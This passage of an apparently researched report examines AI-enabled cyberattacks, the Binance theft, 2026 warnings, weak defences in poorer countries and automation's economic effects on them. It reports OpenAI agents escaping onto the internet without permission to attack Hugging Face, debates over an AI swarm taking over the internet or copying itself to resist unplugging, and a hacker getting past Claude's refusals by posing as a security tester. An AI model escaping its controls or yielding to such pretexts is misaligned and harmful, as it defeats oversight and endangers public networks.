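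Neither discovery put many people in danger. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and American standards have ruled out 1024-bit RSA for new signatures since about 2014, although some old equipment still uses it. The discoverers also announced both findings. It would be far worse if someone found a similar flaw in a widely used scheme and kept it secret. There is no evidence that this has happened, but anyone keeping such a secret would try not to leave evidence.

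Recovery would also be unusually slow. In 2017, researchers discovered that a common type of security chip produced weak RSA keys. Estonia had used the chip in about 760,000 national identity cards, which people need to sign contracts and collect prescriptions. The government suspended the cards' certificates about two months after learning of the flaw, and cardholders had to update them. Estonia is small and well organised, and it learned of the flaw before any known attack. The United States expects its move from RSA to quantum-resistant schemes to take until 2035. If someone broke RSA outright, every country would have to make that move in a hurry while attackers could forge signatures.

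### Why terrorists have hardly used cyberattacks

Cyberterrorism is a politically motivated cyberattack by a non-state group meant to cause serious harm or fear among civilians. Governments have warned of it since the 1990s, but nobody has documented a death from it.

The best-known cases are not impressive as cyberattacks. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials and gave them to the Islamic State, which published them as a list of people to kill. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In the same year, a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, but French investigators traced the attack to hackers working for Russia. The group that claimed responsibility for the overflowing tank in Texas presented itself as activists, but security researchers linked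 it to Russian military intelligence.

One explanation for this thin record is that terrorists lack the skill. *Cyberterror: Prospects and Implications*, a 1999 study from the Naval Postgraduate School, estimated that a group starting from nothing would need two to four years before it could attack several systems with its own tools, and six to ten years before it could cause mass disruption against varied defences. AI has greatly weakened this explanation, because a group with an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would not have to spend years training people.

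The other explanation is that terrorists prefer bombs and guns. In *Reality Check* (2014), the terrorism researcher Maura Conway argued that car bombs are cheaper, simpler and more destructive than cyberattacks, and get more media attention. A computer failure also looks like an accident, so unlike a bomber, someone who wants to frighten people with one has to persuade them that it was an attack.

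The history fits this second explanation better. At its height, the Islamic State governed millions of people and took in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It could have built a serious hacking team, but it spent the money on fighters and explosives. Had it tried, it might still have struggled to hire good hackers, since few would have wanted to work for it.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a weaker test. Police found in 2000 that companies connected with the sect had written software for dozens of firms and about ten government agencies. There is no sign that the sect used this access to attack anyone, but by then its leaders were in custody and it may no longer have wanted to attack at all.

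Suppose that out of 100 violent groups, 2 want to carry out a destructive cyberattack and 5 have the skill. If interest and skill are unrelated, the expected number of groups with both is 0.1. If AI raised the number of groups with the skill to 80, the expected number with both would rise sixteenfold to 1.6, but it could not exceed two unless more groups became interested.

Terrorists could become more interested in cyberattacks if the attacks became more destructive, because car bombs appeal to them partly because no cyberattack has killed as many people. There is no evidence that this change has begun. The lack of past attacks is therefore better evidence of what terrorists have wanted than of what they will be able to do. Even two interested groups could be enough to cause a disaster.

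### How much AI contributed to the Binance theft

North Korea's hackers have both skill and motive, so the Binance theft is a better guide to how the most skilled attackers work in 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives Binance's own account of the attack. In June, an employee who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its customers' currency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the employee's computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, ran code from a fictitious company after a video interview with its supposed chief executive. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one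 of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers.

Nine days later they began to move the money. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and others. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to work out new procedures to cancel permissions the hackers were using. The last transfer came almost four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets ended up frozen.

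In an interview covered by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), Binance founder Changpeng Zhao responded that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said that apart from using Binance's own AI tool, the hackers had relied on classic methods and "none of it required a model". Both men have something to gain, since a founder would rather blame a new technology than old mistakes, and Segal's company sells a system that watches video calls for suspicious activity. Segal's version fits Binance's timeline better because fake interviews and malicious downloads are much older than capable AI agents.

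The laundering afterwards probably involved less AI than it appeared to. The hackers or their helpers made about 40,000 transactions through roughly 12,000 wallets, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Greig reported that Tom Robinson, co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic, thought they were probably using ordinary automation with a person watching over it, rather than an AI agent.

The hackers also destroyed their tools and many of their traces, so they could have used AI to write code or invent the fake company without leaving evidence. AI's known contribution was small, apart from the tool that Binance supplied. The theft took an experienced state group nearly five months. The tests of recent models suggest that AI could help less experienced groups attempt something similar, but nothing known about the Binance case confirms this.

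Despite the amount stolen, the theft did less harm to the public than the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Binance closed for several days. It told the Associated Press (*FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance*, 2026) that its reserves in the same currencies covered 90% of the missing assets, and it promised to repay every customer. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director at the FBI, pointed to the harm to people outside the exchange, because North Korea uses stolen money to pay for weapons of mass destruction.

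### The warnings of 2026 and the replies

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Reuters, in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026), called the three-page statement light on details and noted that it mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) described the warning as unprecedented and linked it to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might soon catch up with American AI.

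More than 100 organisations followed in August with an open letter that warned of a "limited window" to prepare and named hospitals among the likely victims (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). According to *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026), they fear that attacks will speed up faster than defenders can respond. OpenAI and Anthropic, which backed the letter, sell models that defenders would have to buy.

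Both warnings have held up well on capability. The Five Eyes agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations, and within six months two such models had completed UK AISI's Zero Energy range. But both warnings were vague about what would happen, including how an attacker would get from a successful break-in to a long blackout or a closed hospital.

Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. That summer, agents inside OpenAI had got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Amodei was concerned that a more capable version of that swarm would build a botnet, a large network of hijacked computers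 under one controller.

Many security experts were unconvinced by Amodei's warning. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, called it "not a credible warning" in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026). He objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many machines, or how the botnet would survive or escape the police. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, also found experts who doubted that the scenario was feasible.

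Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, made a related claim that nobody could unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need what are effectively supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres, so there was "zero chance" of such a model running in the wild.

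Tait's reply works against Coxon but only partly against Amodei, because the hijacked machines in a botnet do not have to run the AI. In 2016 a botnet called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers with a very small program, and its users made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for many people for several hours. An AI could likewise stay in one data centre and direct simple programs elsewhere. The data centre's owner could switch the AI off, but only after noticing what it was doing. Tait's argument may also soon stop applying to models as capable as today's, since these may run on a consumer graphics card within about a year.

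Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor what their agents do, restrict their permissions and look for strange behaviour. He accepted that this would mean giving up some speed and capability. His advice suits a company whose own agents escape its control, as OpenAI's did, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who runs an open-weight model and doesn't want to restrain it.

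Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the summer's incidents seriously but complained of "magical thinking". He said people assume that an AI able to hack everything could therefore control everything, and could therefore kill everyone. The Ukrainian power cuts support his objection to the step from hacking to control, because the hackers controlled the grid for only a few hours before engineers drove out and took it back. Such a recovery depends on staff who still know how to run the equipment by hand, and on attackers hitting only a few places at a time.

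Martin's objection is the hardest to answer, because the internet consists of billions of machines from thousands of manufacturers, and Amodei did not explain how a swarm would take and hold them all. But a swarm could cause a disaster with far fewer machines. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached less than 1% of Windows computers and erased no data, yet it cost billions of dollars. A swarm that destroyed the data on those same machines could do more damage than NotPetya, and the sceptics' arguments are much weaker against an attack of that size.

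## Why poorer countries are harder to defend

After the NotPetya cyberattack, Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days, partly because it could buy new computers at short notice and pay hundreds of people to work around the clock. Few governments in poorer countries (those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income) could do this, so the same break-in can do more lasting damage there.

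### What a country needs to withstand an attack

A country under attack needs trained people to find the intruder and a national team to coordinate them. It recovers faster if its software is current, its backups are out of the attacker's reach and it has money to replace what was damaged. If the attacker is using a commercial AI model, it also helps to have a contact at the company that runs it.

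The best international figures on cyber defence show that poorer countries are less likely to have a national team for responding to cyberattacks. *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), the newest edition of a survey by the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for digital technology), found such teams in 89% of high-income countries, 70% of upper-middle-income countries, 67% of lower-middle-income countries and 46% of low-income countries.

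The real differences are probably larger, because the index records only whether a measure exists, not how good it is. For example, a country gets the same credit for a team of four as for a team of 400.

Thirty-six African countries answered a survey for INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). Only 17% of them have a police cybercrime unit with more than 100 people, and many units have fewer than ten. Among the agencies surveyed, 94% lacked tools for examining computers after a crime and 78% reported inadequate budgets. Police investigate attacks rather than repair hospitals' networks, so these figures are only an indirect guide to how fast a country would recover.

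Backups are harder to compare. In the same survey, 66% of agencies said that ransomware victims could not recover their locked files, but a victim with a good backup would not need to unlock them.

Software in many African networks is also out of date. INTERPOL found that the flaws attackers used were mostly well known and easy to exploit. In December 2024 Namibia's national telecoms company lost about 500,000 customer records after leaving an administration page open to the internet.

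Attackers can exploit weaknesses like these without the best AI. The open-weight models available since August are probably good enough, so AI becomes dangerous to a country with weak defences sooner than to one with strong defences.

INTERPOL reports that African police lack clear legal channels for requesting data even from Meta and TikTok, which have operated in their countries for years, so they are unlikely to have better channels to AI companies. Britain has contacts with these companies through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

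### Costa Rica in 2022

In April 2022 a ransomware gang called Conti locked computers at Costa Rica's Ministry of Finance and then at other parts of the government. The World Bank's *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024) counts more than 20 affected agencies. Conti demanded $20 million not to publish the data it had stolen, which included citizens' tax returns, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. The government refused to pay.

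The tax and customs systems went down, which disrupted imports and exports. The treasury could no longer pay salaries automatically. Civil servants had to apply for their pay by email or on paper (Reed, 2022). In May the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency, the first by any country over a cyberattack.

On 31 May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The national digital health records system went offline, and Hive asked for $5 million in bitcoin. A specialist quoted by Q Costa Rica said he had seen agencies struggle to restore services because they ran on outdated software, and that some had nobody working on security.

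The disruption lasted until about the end of June. The United States, Israel and Spain helped restore services, and the American government offered $10 million for information about Conti's leaders. European and American police shut Hive down in January 2023, too late to help the hospitals.

Vergara Cobos puts the cost at 2.4% of a year's GDP, or roughly $1.6 billion. A later World Bank text, republished by eTrade for all, gives the figure as "up to" 2.4%. CYE's *Cyberattacks may cost taxpayers more as governments shun ransomware payments* (2022) cites reported losses of about $30 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over two months. The two estimates are close enough that they may share a source. Costa Rica's economy still grew by more than 4% that year, so companies probably made up some of the lost trade once customs reopened.

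Even if the true cost was only a quarter of the estimate, it was very large relative to the country's economy. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost more in absolute terms, but less than 0.1% of Britain's GDP.

Costa Rica was an upper-middle-income country by the World Bank's classification, politically stable and on good terms with governments that could send experts. A low-income country would start with fewer resources and might wait longer for help, especially if several governments needed the same experts in the same month.

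Two later African cases ended better. In August 2025, ransomware stopped Nigeria's customs service from clearing cargo at the main ports. The delays led to an estimated $18 million in storage fees, according to INTERPOL. The same month, a suspected ransomware attack reached the systems that monitor Uganda's power grid, but the grid company used its backup procedures to restore service. Uganda is a low-income country, so good preparation is possible without much money.

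### The theft of Mexican government data

Costa Rica's attackers managed without modern AI, but a hacker who broke into Mexican government computers between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 had help from Anthropic's Claude. Gambit Security, an Israeli company cited by Claims Journal (2026), said the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit named the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility as victims.

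At first, Claude warned that the requests looked malicious. The hacker claimed to be testing the systems' security for a reward, kept trying, and eventually got past Claude's refusals. Gambit says Claude then carried out thousands of commands on government networks, and that the hacker consulted ChatGPT when Claude got stuck.

The hacker's use of Claude is well established. Anthropic investigated, confirmed that the hacker had bypassed its safeguards and banned the accounts. Gambit had also found the hacker's conversations with Claude exposed online. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes this as an important difference from the 2025 espionage campaign, for which outsiders had no technical evidence.

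The extent of the damage is less certain. The electoral institute said it had found no intrusion, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. OpenAI said its models had refused to help. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million records cannot each belong to a different living Mexican, although Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* quotes Gambit as counting that many "identities". Live Science also describes a small group of attackers, while Check Point describes one person. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Nobody has shown what happened to the data after it was stolen.

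Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked Gambit's findings to an April 2026 campaign against a Mexican transport organisation and other targets, including federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. A separate group attacked Brazilian financial companies. Unit 42 inferred the use of AI partly from the attackers' trial and error and their file names, which is weaker evidence than Gambit's transcripts.

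The attackers in both campaigns made basic mistakes, such as leaving their own server open to anyone. People this careless would have struggled to run such campaigns a few years earlier. Their mistakes also helped researchers find them, but Mexico had to rely on a foreign company to notice the attack.

Mexico is an upper-middle-income country too, and evidence from poorer countries is thinner. INTERPOL (2026) said in an August press release that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa. But the figure probably means that about 20 of the 36 countries that responded to the underlying survey see AI used in cybercrime at least some of the time. The survey gives 47% for "occasionally" and 8% for "frequently". A single crime cannot involve AI occasionally, and the percentages match 17 and 3 of the 36 countries.

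According to INTERPOL, reported losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim barely changed, at about $5,500, so almost all of the increase came from the larger number of identified victims. One would expect this pattern if AI made attempts cheaper, but more victims may also have come forward.

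### Whose resilience counts when a company releases a model

If societies use the adaptation buffer to prepare, as Toner proposes, a company might seem free to release a risky model once defenders are ready.

Resilience in rich countries does not by itself justify releasing a risky model's weights openly, because open weights reach every country on the same day and defenders in different countries will not be ready at the same time. American hospitals and banks may be able to cope with a new model when hospitals in Chad cannot. Some protections also take years to build, such as a ministry that keeps competent staff or agencies that trust each other enough to share bad news.

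The harm could also last long after the attacks. Suppose a region recovering from war sets up its own digital bank, and thieves using AI keep robbing it until customers return to cash. A foreign company might later sell the region a secure system, but local engineers would have lost the chance to learn how to build one, and the region would depend on the seller.

The formula for exposed time shows how much a delay would help. Suppose defenders in a rich and a poor country get a new capability in month 0, and attackers get it in month 8. The rich country patches its systems in six months and is safe, while the poor country takes 30 months and is exposed for 22. Delaying the release by six months, so that attackers get the capability in month 14, cuts the exposure to 16 months. Halving the poor country's patching time instead cuts it to seven, and doing both cuts it to one. With these invented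 numbers, the objection supports helping slow defenders more than it supports holding models back.

Delaying open models for longer also has a downside, because they may be the first powerful defensive tools that a small utility in a poor country can rely on. How much they help depends on whether anyone there has the time and training to use them. They would help much more in India, which has a huge software industry, than in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

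Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) discuss a wider set of dangers in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They define highly capable AI as systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work, which is close to AGI. They describe six risks: economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, more durable dictatorships, manipulation, cultural subordination and loss of control over the AI itself. They argue that weak institutions and recurring wars make several of these risks worse in the Global South.

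The paper's section on conflict is the most relevant to cyberattacks. One side in a war could use AI to disable power or water. If victims can't tell who attacked them, attackers have less reason to hold back and may hit countries outside the war.

Some researchers argue that armed groups in poor countries won't have the knowledge or computers to use such systems. Abungu and colleagues respond that outside powers already arm the sides in these wars. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, face accusations of sending drones and other weapons to Sudan. Groups can also adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers, and prices fall over time.

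This answer has become stronger for cyberattacks since December 2024. A smuggler has to carry a drone across a border, but anyone with a fast connection can download an open-weight model and rent a machine to run it. But access alone doesn't make such attacks likely. Most of the paper's examples concern drones and other weapons, and a militia that can already cut a power line with explosives may see no reason to learn hacking. Foreign criminals are the more immediate danger because they can attack a country without any connection to a local war, as Conti and Hive did in Costa Rica.

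### Fewer computers, but more depends on them

A country with few computers may offer attackers little to break. A clinic that keeps paper records, for example, can go on treating patients when its computer fails. Richer and more connected places also attract more ransomware. South Africa has about 4% of Africa's people but had 92% of the ransomware that the security company TrendAI detected on the continent in 2025, according to INTERPOL, though part of the difference may come from where TrendAI has customers.

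The harm from cyberattacks depends on how often they succeed and how long victims take to recover, as well as on the number of targets. Suppose attackers try 1,000 organisations in a rich country, where 1% of attempts succeed and each victim loses five days of work. In a poorer country they find only 200 targets, but 5% of attempts succeed and each victim loses 20 days. Both countries have 10 victims, but the rich country loses 50 working days in total and the poorer one loses 200.

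Poorer countries are also going online quickly. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026) found that connectivity improved most in low- and lower-middle-income economies. Some countries built digital services before they could protect them, and ITU warned in its 2024 index that this leaves people already online less secure.

A country with few computers can still depend heavily on one system, such as mobile money. Customers pay by phone from an account tied to their phone number, often without a bank account. In Kenya, one service, M-Pesa, handles most of these payments. If it stopped for a week, many families could not buy food or receive money from relatives, and few shops could switch to bank cards.

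Thieves already target these accounts one at a time. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card and then empties the account. INTERPOL reports that this fraud rose by 327% in Kenya in 2025, with more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and about $3.8 million stolen, or about $31 per card. Thieves can evidently profit from robbing people with very little money if each attempt costs little, and AI that can talk to customer service staff could reduce that cost further.

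Digital identity systems concentrate risk in a similar way. Once banks, phone companies and government offices all rely on one identity database, a failure there can affect all of them. A leak is also hard to undo, because people can't change their fingerprints or date of birth. Linking phone registrations to national identity numbers did reduce fraud in Nigeria in 2024, but criminals responded by moving to countries with weaker checks, including Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania.

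### Whether defences can be copied or bought

Rich countries could do much of the defensive work for everyone. When an American company fixes a flaw in a program, users in Malawi can install the fix for free. Laws and plans are also easy to copy. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of countries with a national cybersecurity strategy rose from 107 to 132, and nine African countries adopted their first.

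Even free defences spread slowly. DNSSEC is a public standard that helps stop attackers from sending people to a fake website when they type in a real address. According to figures that ITU cites, 0.43% of African providers had adopted it by late 2023, compared with 11.28% in Europe. Adoption is low even in Europe, which suggests that money is not the only obstacle. Someone also has to set up the system and keep it working.

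Hiring security companies is difficult too. Participants in a conference session covered by MEA Tech Watch concluded that weak competition among these companies in many emerging economies makes their services more expensive and worse. Computer Weekly cites an estimate that the world needs 4.8 million more security workers, so employers in rich countries have good reason to hire the people poorer countries train. Defensive AI could ease the shortage if it did most of the work by itself. Lohn hopes that small organisations will gain the most from it, and the same hope applies to small countries, but they would have to withstand attacks until it is available.

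Cloud providers can partly make up for the shortage. If a ministry moves its email and records to Microsoft or Amazon, the provider's engineers patch the servers and watch for intruders, just as they do for American customers. In 2022, Ukraine moved important government data to foreign data centres, out of reach of Russian missiles.

This is probably the best of the three replies for ordinary office systems. It helps much less with a pump controller or a phone company's procedure for replacing SIM cards. Customers still have to set up their accounts safely, and INTERPOL lists badly configured cloud services among the weaknesses that criminals' automated tools look for. Direct evidence is scarce because the available studies do not compare how countries fare with and without the cloud. A government that moves everything abroad also takes on a political risk, as foreign users of Anthropic's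 models discovered in June 2026.

### Programmes that build defences

Better security could pay for itself through economic growth. According to eTrade for all's summary of the World Bank study, a developing country that moved from the quarter of countries with the most cyber incidents to the quarter with the fewest could see GDP per person rise by 1.5%. The estimate is uncertain because well-run countries may have both fewer incidents and faster growth. The incident data may also be incomplete, as Vergara Cobos thinks more than 40% of incidents go unreported.

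Much of the existing aid is part of larger programs. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* describes security support within a loan for public administration in the Dominican Republic, funding for the Brazilian state of Sergipe and training for officials in Costa Rica. Britain pays for INTERPOL's joint operation against cybercrime in Africa. One INTERPOL operation against online scams there led to 651 arrests and recovered $4.3 million, less than 1% of the losses reported for 2025.

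In 2023, the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity, a substantial sum for a country of five million people. The promise came a year after an attack that may have cost more than 60 times as much.

The programmes for the poorest countries reach many governments but few people in each. In 2023, 140 countries took part in ITU's regional exercises, in which response teams practise handling an attack. ITU's Cyber for Good project has given training, fellowships and security tools to 32 of the least developed countries and six small island states. ITU also ran a training project for women in cybersecurity that received 1,002 applications and took 245 participants from 50 countries, about five per country.

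## How automation could cut incomes in poorer countries, and what replacing them would cost

A government that cannot afford a full team of cyber defenders today would have even less money for one if automation reduced the country's exports. Many poorer countries earn foreign currency from work that employers moved there because wages were low, such as sewing clothes, answering phones and entering data. If machines elsewhere do this work for less, those countries would lose the income even if they don't automate any work themselves.

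If AI replaced outsourced workers in the Philippines, the money they bring in would end up with foreign companies instead. The country's outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025 with about 1.9 million workers, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That is about $21,000 per worker. Suppose an American bank pays a company in Manila $21 million a year for 1,000 workers, then replaces 600 of them with an AI service that costs $3 million a year. The Philippines loses $12.6 million a year in exports. The bank keeps $9.6 million of this and the AI company receives the rest. Any profit would be recorded mostly in the United States, where the Philippine government can't tax it.

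### How the world can get richer while a country gets poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe this loss with a simple model. Capital K, which includes machines and the skills of educated workers, combines with unskilled labour L to produce the world's output Y:

Y = K^α · L^(1−α)

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so the wage is (1 − α)Y/L. When machines take over some of the workers' tasks, α rises. Output grows, which pushes wages up, but workers get a smaller share of it, which pushes wages down. Wages fall overall if capital is not too plentiful:

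K/L < e^(1/(1−α))

In this model, automation raises output once there is more than one unit of capital per worker. If α rises from 0.4 to 0.5 in a world with two units per worker, output rises by 7% and wages fall by 11%. A country that supplies a fifth of the world's labour and owns no capital loses 11% of its income, while the rest of the world gains almost 10%. With eight units of capital per worker, the same change would raise wages by about 3%, because output would grow by 23%.

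If the winners and losers lived in one country, its government could tax the winners to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders, and that governments care mostly about their own citizens.

The loss may be temporary. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and in the simplest version of the model the added capital eventually makes workers better off than before. But a transition period of two or three years could end before wages recovered.

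The long run also looks worse if machines can replace workers completely, as an AGI with good robots could. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the long-run gains from higher productivity then go to the owners of natural resources. This might help a country with cobalt or copper, or at least whoever controls its mines, but not a country whose main asset is its workers. AI may also help factories use less of these resources, which could hurt the countries that export them.

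Poorer countries could lose future growth as well as current income. South Korea was once advised to specialise in rice, which it grew well. It chose industry instead and, like much of East Asia, moved from cheap manufactured goods to complex ones. The exports brought jobs, skills, foreign currency and tax revenue at the same time. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that cheap factory labour alone will no longer be enough for other countries to repeat this. Countries might start with services instead, but the two economists warn that the services easiest to outsource may also be the easiest to automate.

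Evidence on how industrial robots in rich countries affect poorer ones is mixed. The economist Marius Faber found that robots in American factories reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that exported competing goods. In *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that rich countries that used more robots also imported more from poorer ones, because their factories grew and needed more parts and materials. Early AGI could weaken that effect by automating the suppliers' work too.

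Tax revenue would fall along with wages, because most governments tax labour more heavily than anything else. They would have less money just when more people need help. Poorer countries also struggle to tax the many people who work informally and report no income. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that technology could help with this. A tax office can't easily find out what a taxi driver earns in cash, but a ride-hailing app records every fare.

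### Which jobs are exposed

Researchers estimate a job's exposure to AI by listing its tasks and judging how many of them AI could do or help with. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applies an exposure index to 135 countries, using an index built from nearly 30,000 tasks, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and judgements by AI models. A job is at risk of automation if nearly all its tasks are exposed, but if only some are, AI is more likely to make the worker more productive.

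The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) gives separate figures for these two groups of jobs. Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used a broader measure in *Gen-AI* (2024). All three found that jobs in poorer countries are less exposed.

| Source | What it counts | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|---|
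| Gmyrek and colleagues | Jobs exposed to generative AI | About 15% (low-income) | About 32% (high-income) |
| World Bank | Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) | 14.2% (high-income) |
| World Bank | Jobs AI could make more productive | 16.2% (low- and middle-income) | 18.7% (high-income) |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues | Jobs exposed to AI of any kind | 26% (low-income) | 60% (advanced economies) |

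The figures for poorer countries may be too high, because researchers usually assume that an accountant in Malawi does the same tasks as one in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues compared surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries do much less analytical work, even in the same occupation.

Less than 3% of jobs in low-income countries are at risk from automation, but they include many of the best jobs an ordinary graduate can get, such as clerical work. These jobs helped many women enter the workforce in countries that are now rich. If AI automates them first, a poor country may never develop the office middle class that richer countries have. Gmyrek and colleagues call this danger a "white-collar bypass".

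The losses may also arrive before the gains. Clerks usually have internet access, even in poor countries, so an employer could replace them quickly, but many workers whom AI could help lack that access. In Mali, about 12% of workers have jobs exposed to generative AI, and only a tenth of those workers are online, so 1.2% of all workers could use the technology. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau.

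These estimates cover only what current software can do to tasks on a screen, so they are of little use for predicting the effects of early AGI. A garment worker in Bangladesh counts as barely exposed, although she could lose her job to a robot in Ohio that sews as well as she does. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that AI's effects will depend partly on whether it spreads to manual work.

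So far, the observed effects match the exposure estimates. The report finds that ChatGPT displaced workers much more in high-income countries than elsewhere, and that employment in developing countries grew in the sectors most exposed to AI. In South Asia, generative AI has changed jobs most at companies with ties to foreign markets, where the export argument implies the effects would appear first.

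### Call centres as an early test

Call centres are a good test because language models can already do much of the work and companies have moved so much of it to poorer countries. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year-on-year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after no such falls in the previous 62.

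The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow at about the same rate as other office work. Since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs can't explain the decline. AI is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't rule out others, such as customers switching to apps.

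The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (a 3.7% rise) and now employ 1.68 million. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) attributes this count to the industry's own association, which has an interest in reporting growth. But both sets of numbers can be right. The Philippine count includes office work that involves no phone calls, and it stops at the end of 2025, while Revelio's data continues into 2026. Companies that cut staff in America may also send some of the remaining work to Manila, so total employment can fall while the cheapest location adds jobs.

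AI may help such a location for a while. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that an early AI translation tool on eBay raised exports by 17.5%. Economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that better language tools also make it easier to trade labour between countries. If software can help a worker in Manila answer a customer in French, French companies have a new reason to hire there.

How long this lasts depends on whether demand grows faster than productivity. The Straits Times article, by the Philippine economist JC Punongbayan, cites a study in which AI helped support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. With that gain, a company could handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer people, and would need 15% more business to keep everyone. If AI doubled each worker's output, the company would need twice the business. The head of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has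 said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

The Philippine industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an unrealistic goal, since the old target required growth of 9.6% a year and the new one requires about 4%. American politicians are also trying to bring call centres home. If clients postpone expansion in Manila because of a bill in Congress, the job figures will look as though AI caused the slowdown.

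In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the former call-centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Another 10.8% moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. This looks more like a slow loss of good jobs than the sudden collapse Goertzel describes, though the AI affecting these workers was still well short of AGI.

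### What farming economies could gain

The World Bank is much more optimistic about poorer countries than Goertzel. It says AI could help them achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because it supplies what they lack most, the expertise of people such as doctors and agricultural advisers. Rich countries already have plenty of these experts, so a cheap AI that does part of their work mainly saves money there. In a district with one doctor, it could give thousands of people their first competent diagnosis.

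Farmers could gain too. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that software could advise them on local soil, crops and weather, and help them sell at fair prices without a middleman. A farmer who eats most of what she grows has no wage to lose to automation, so even a modest improvement in her harvest would leave her better off.

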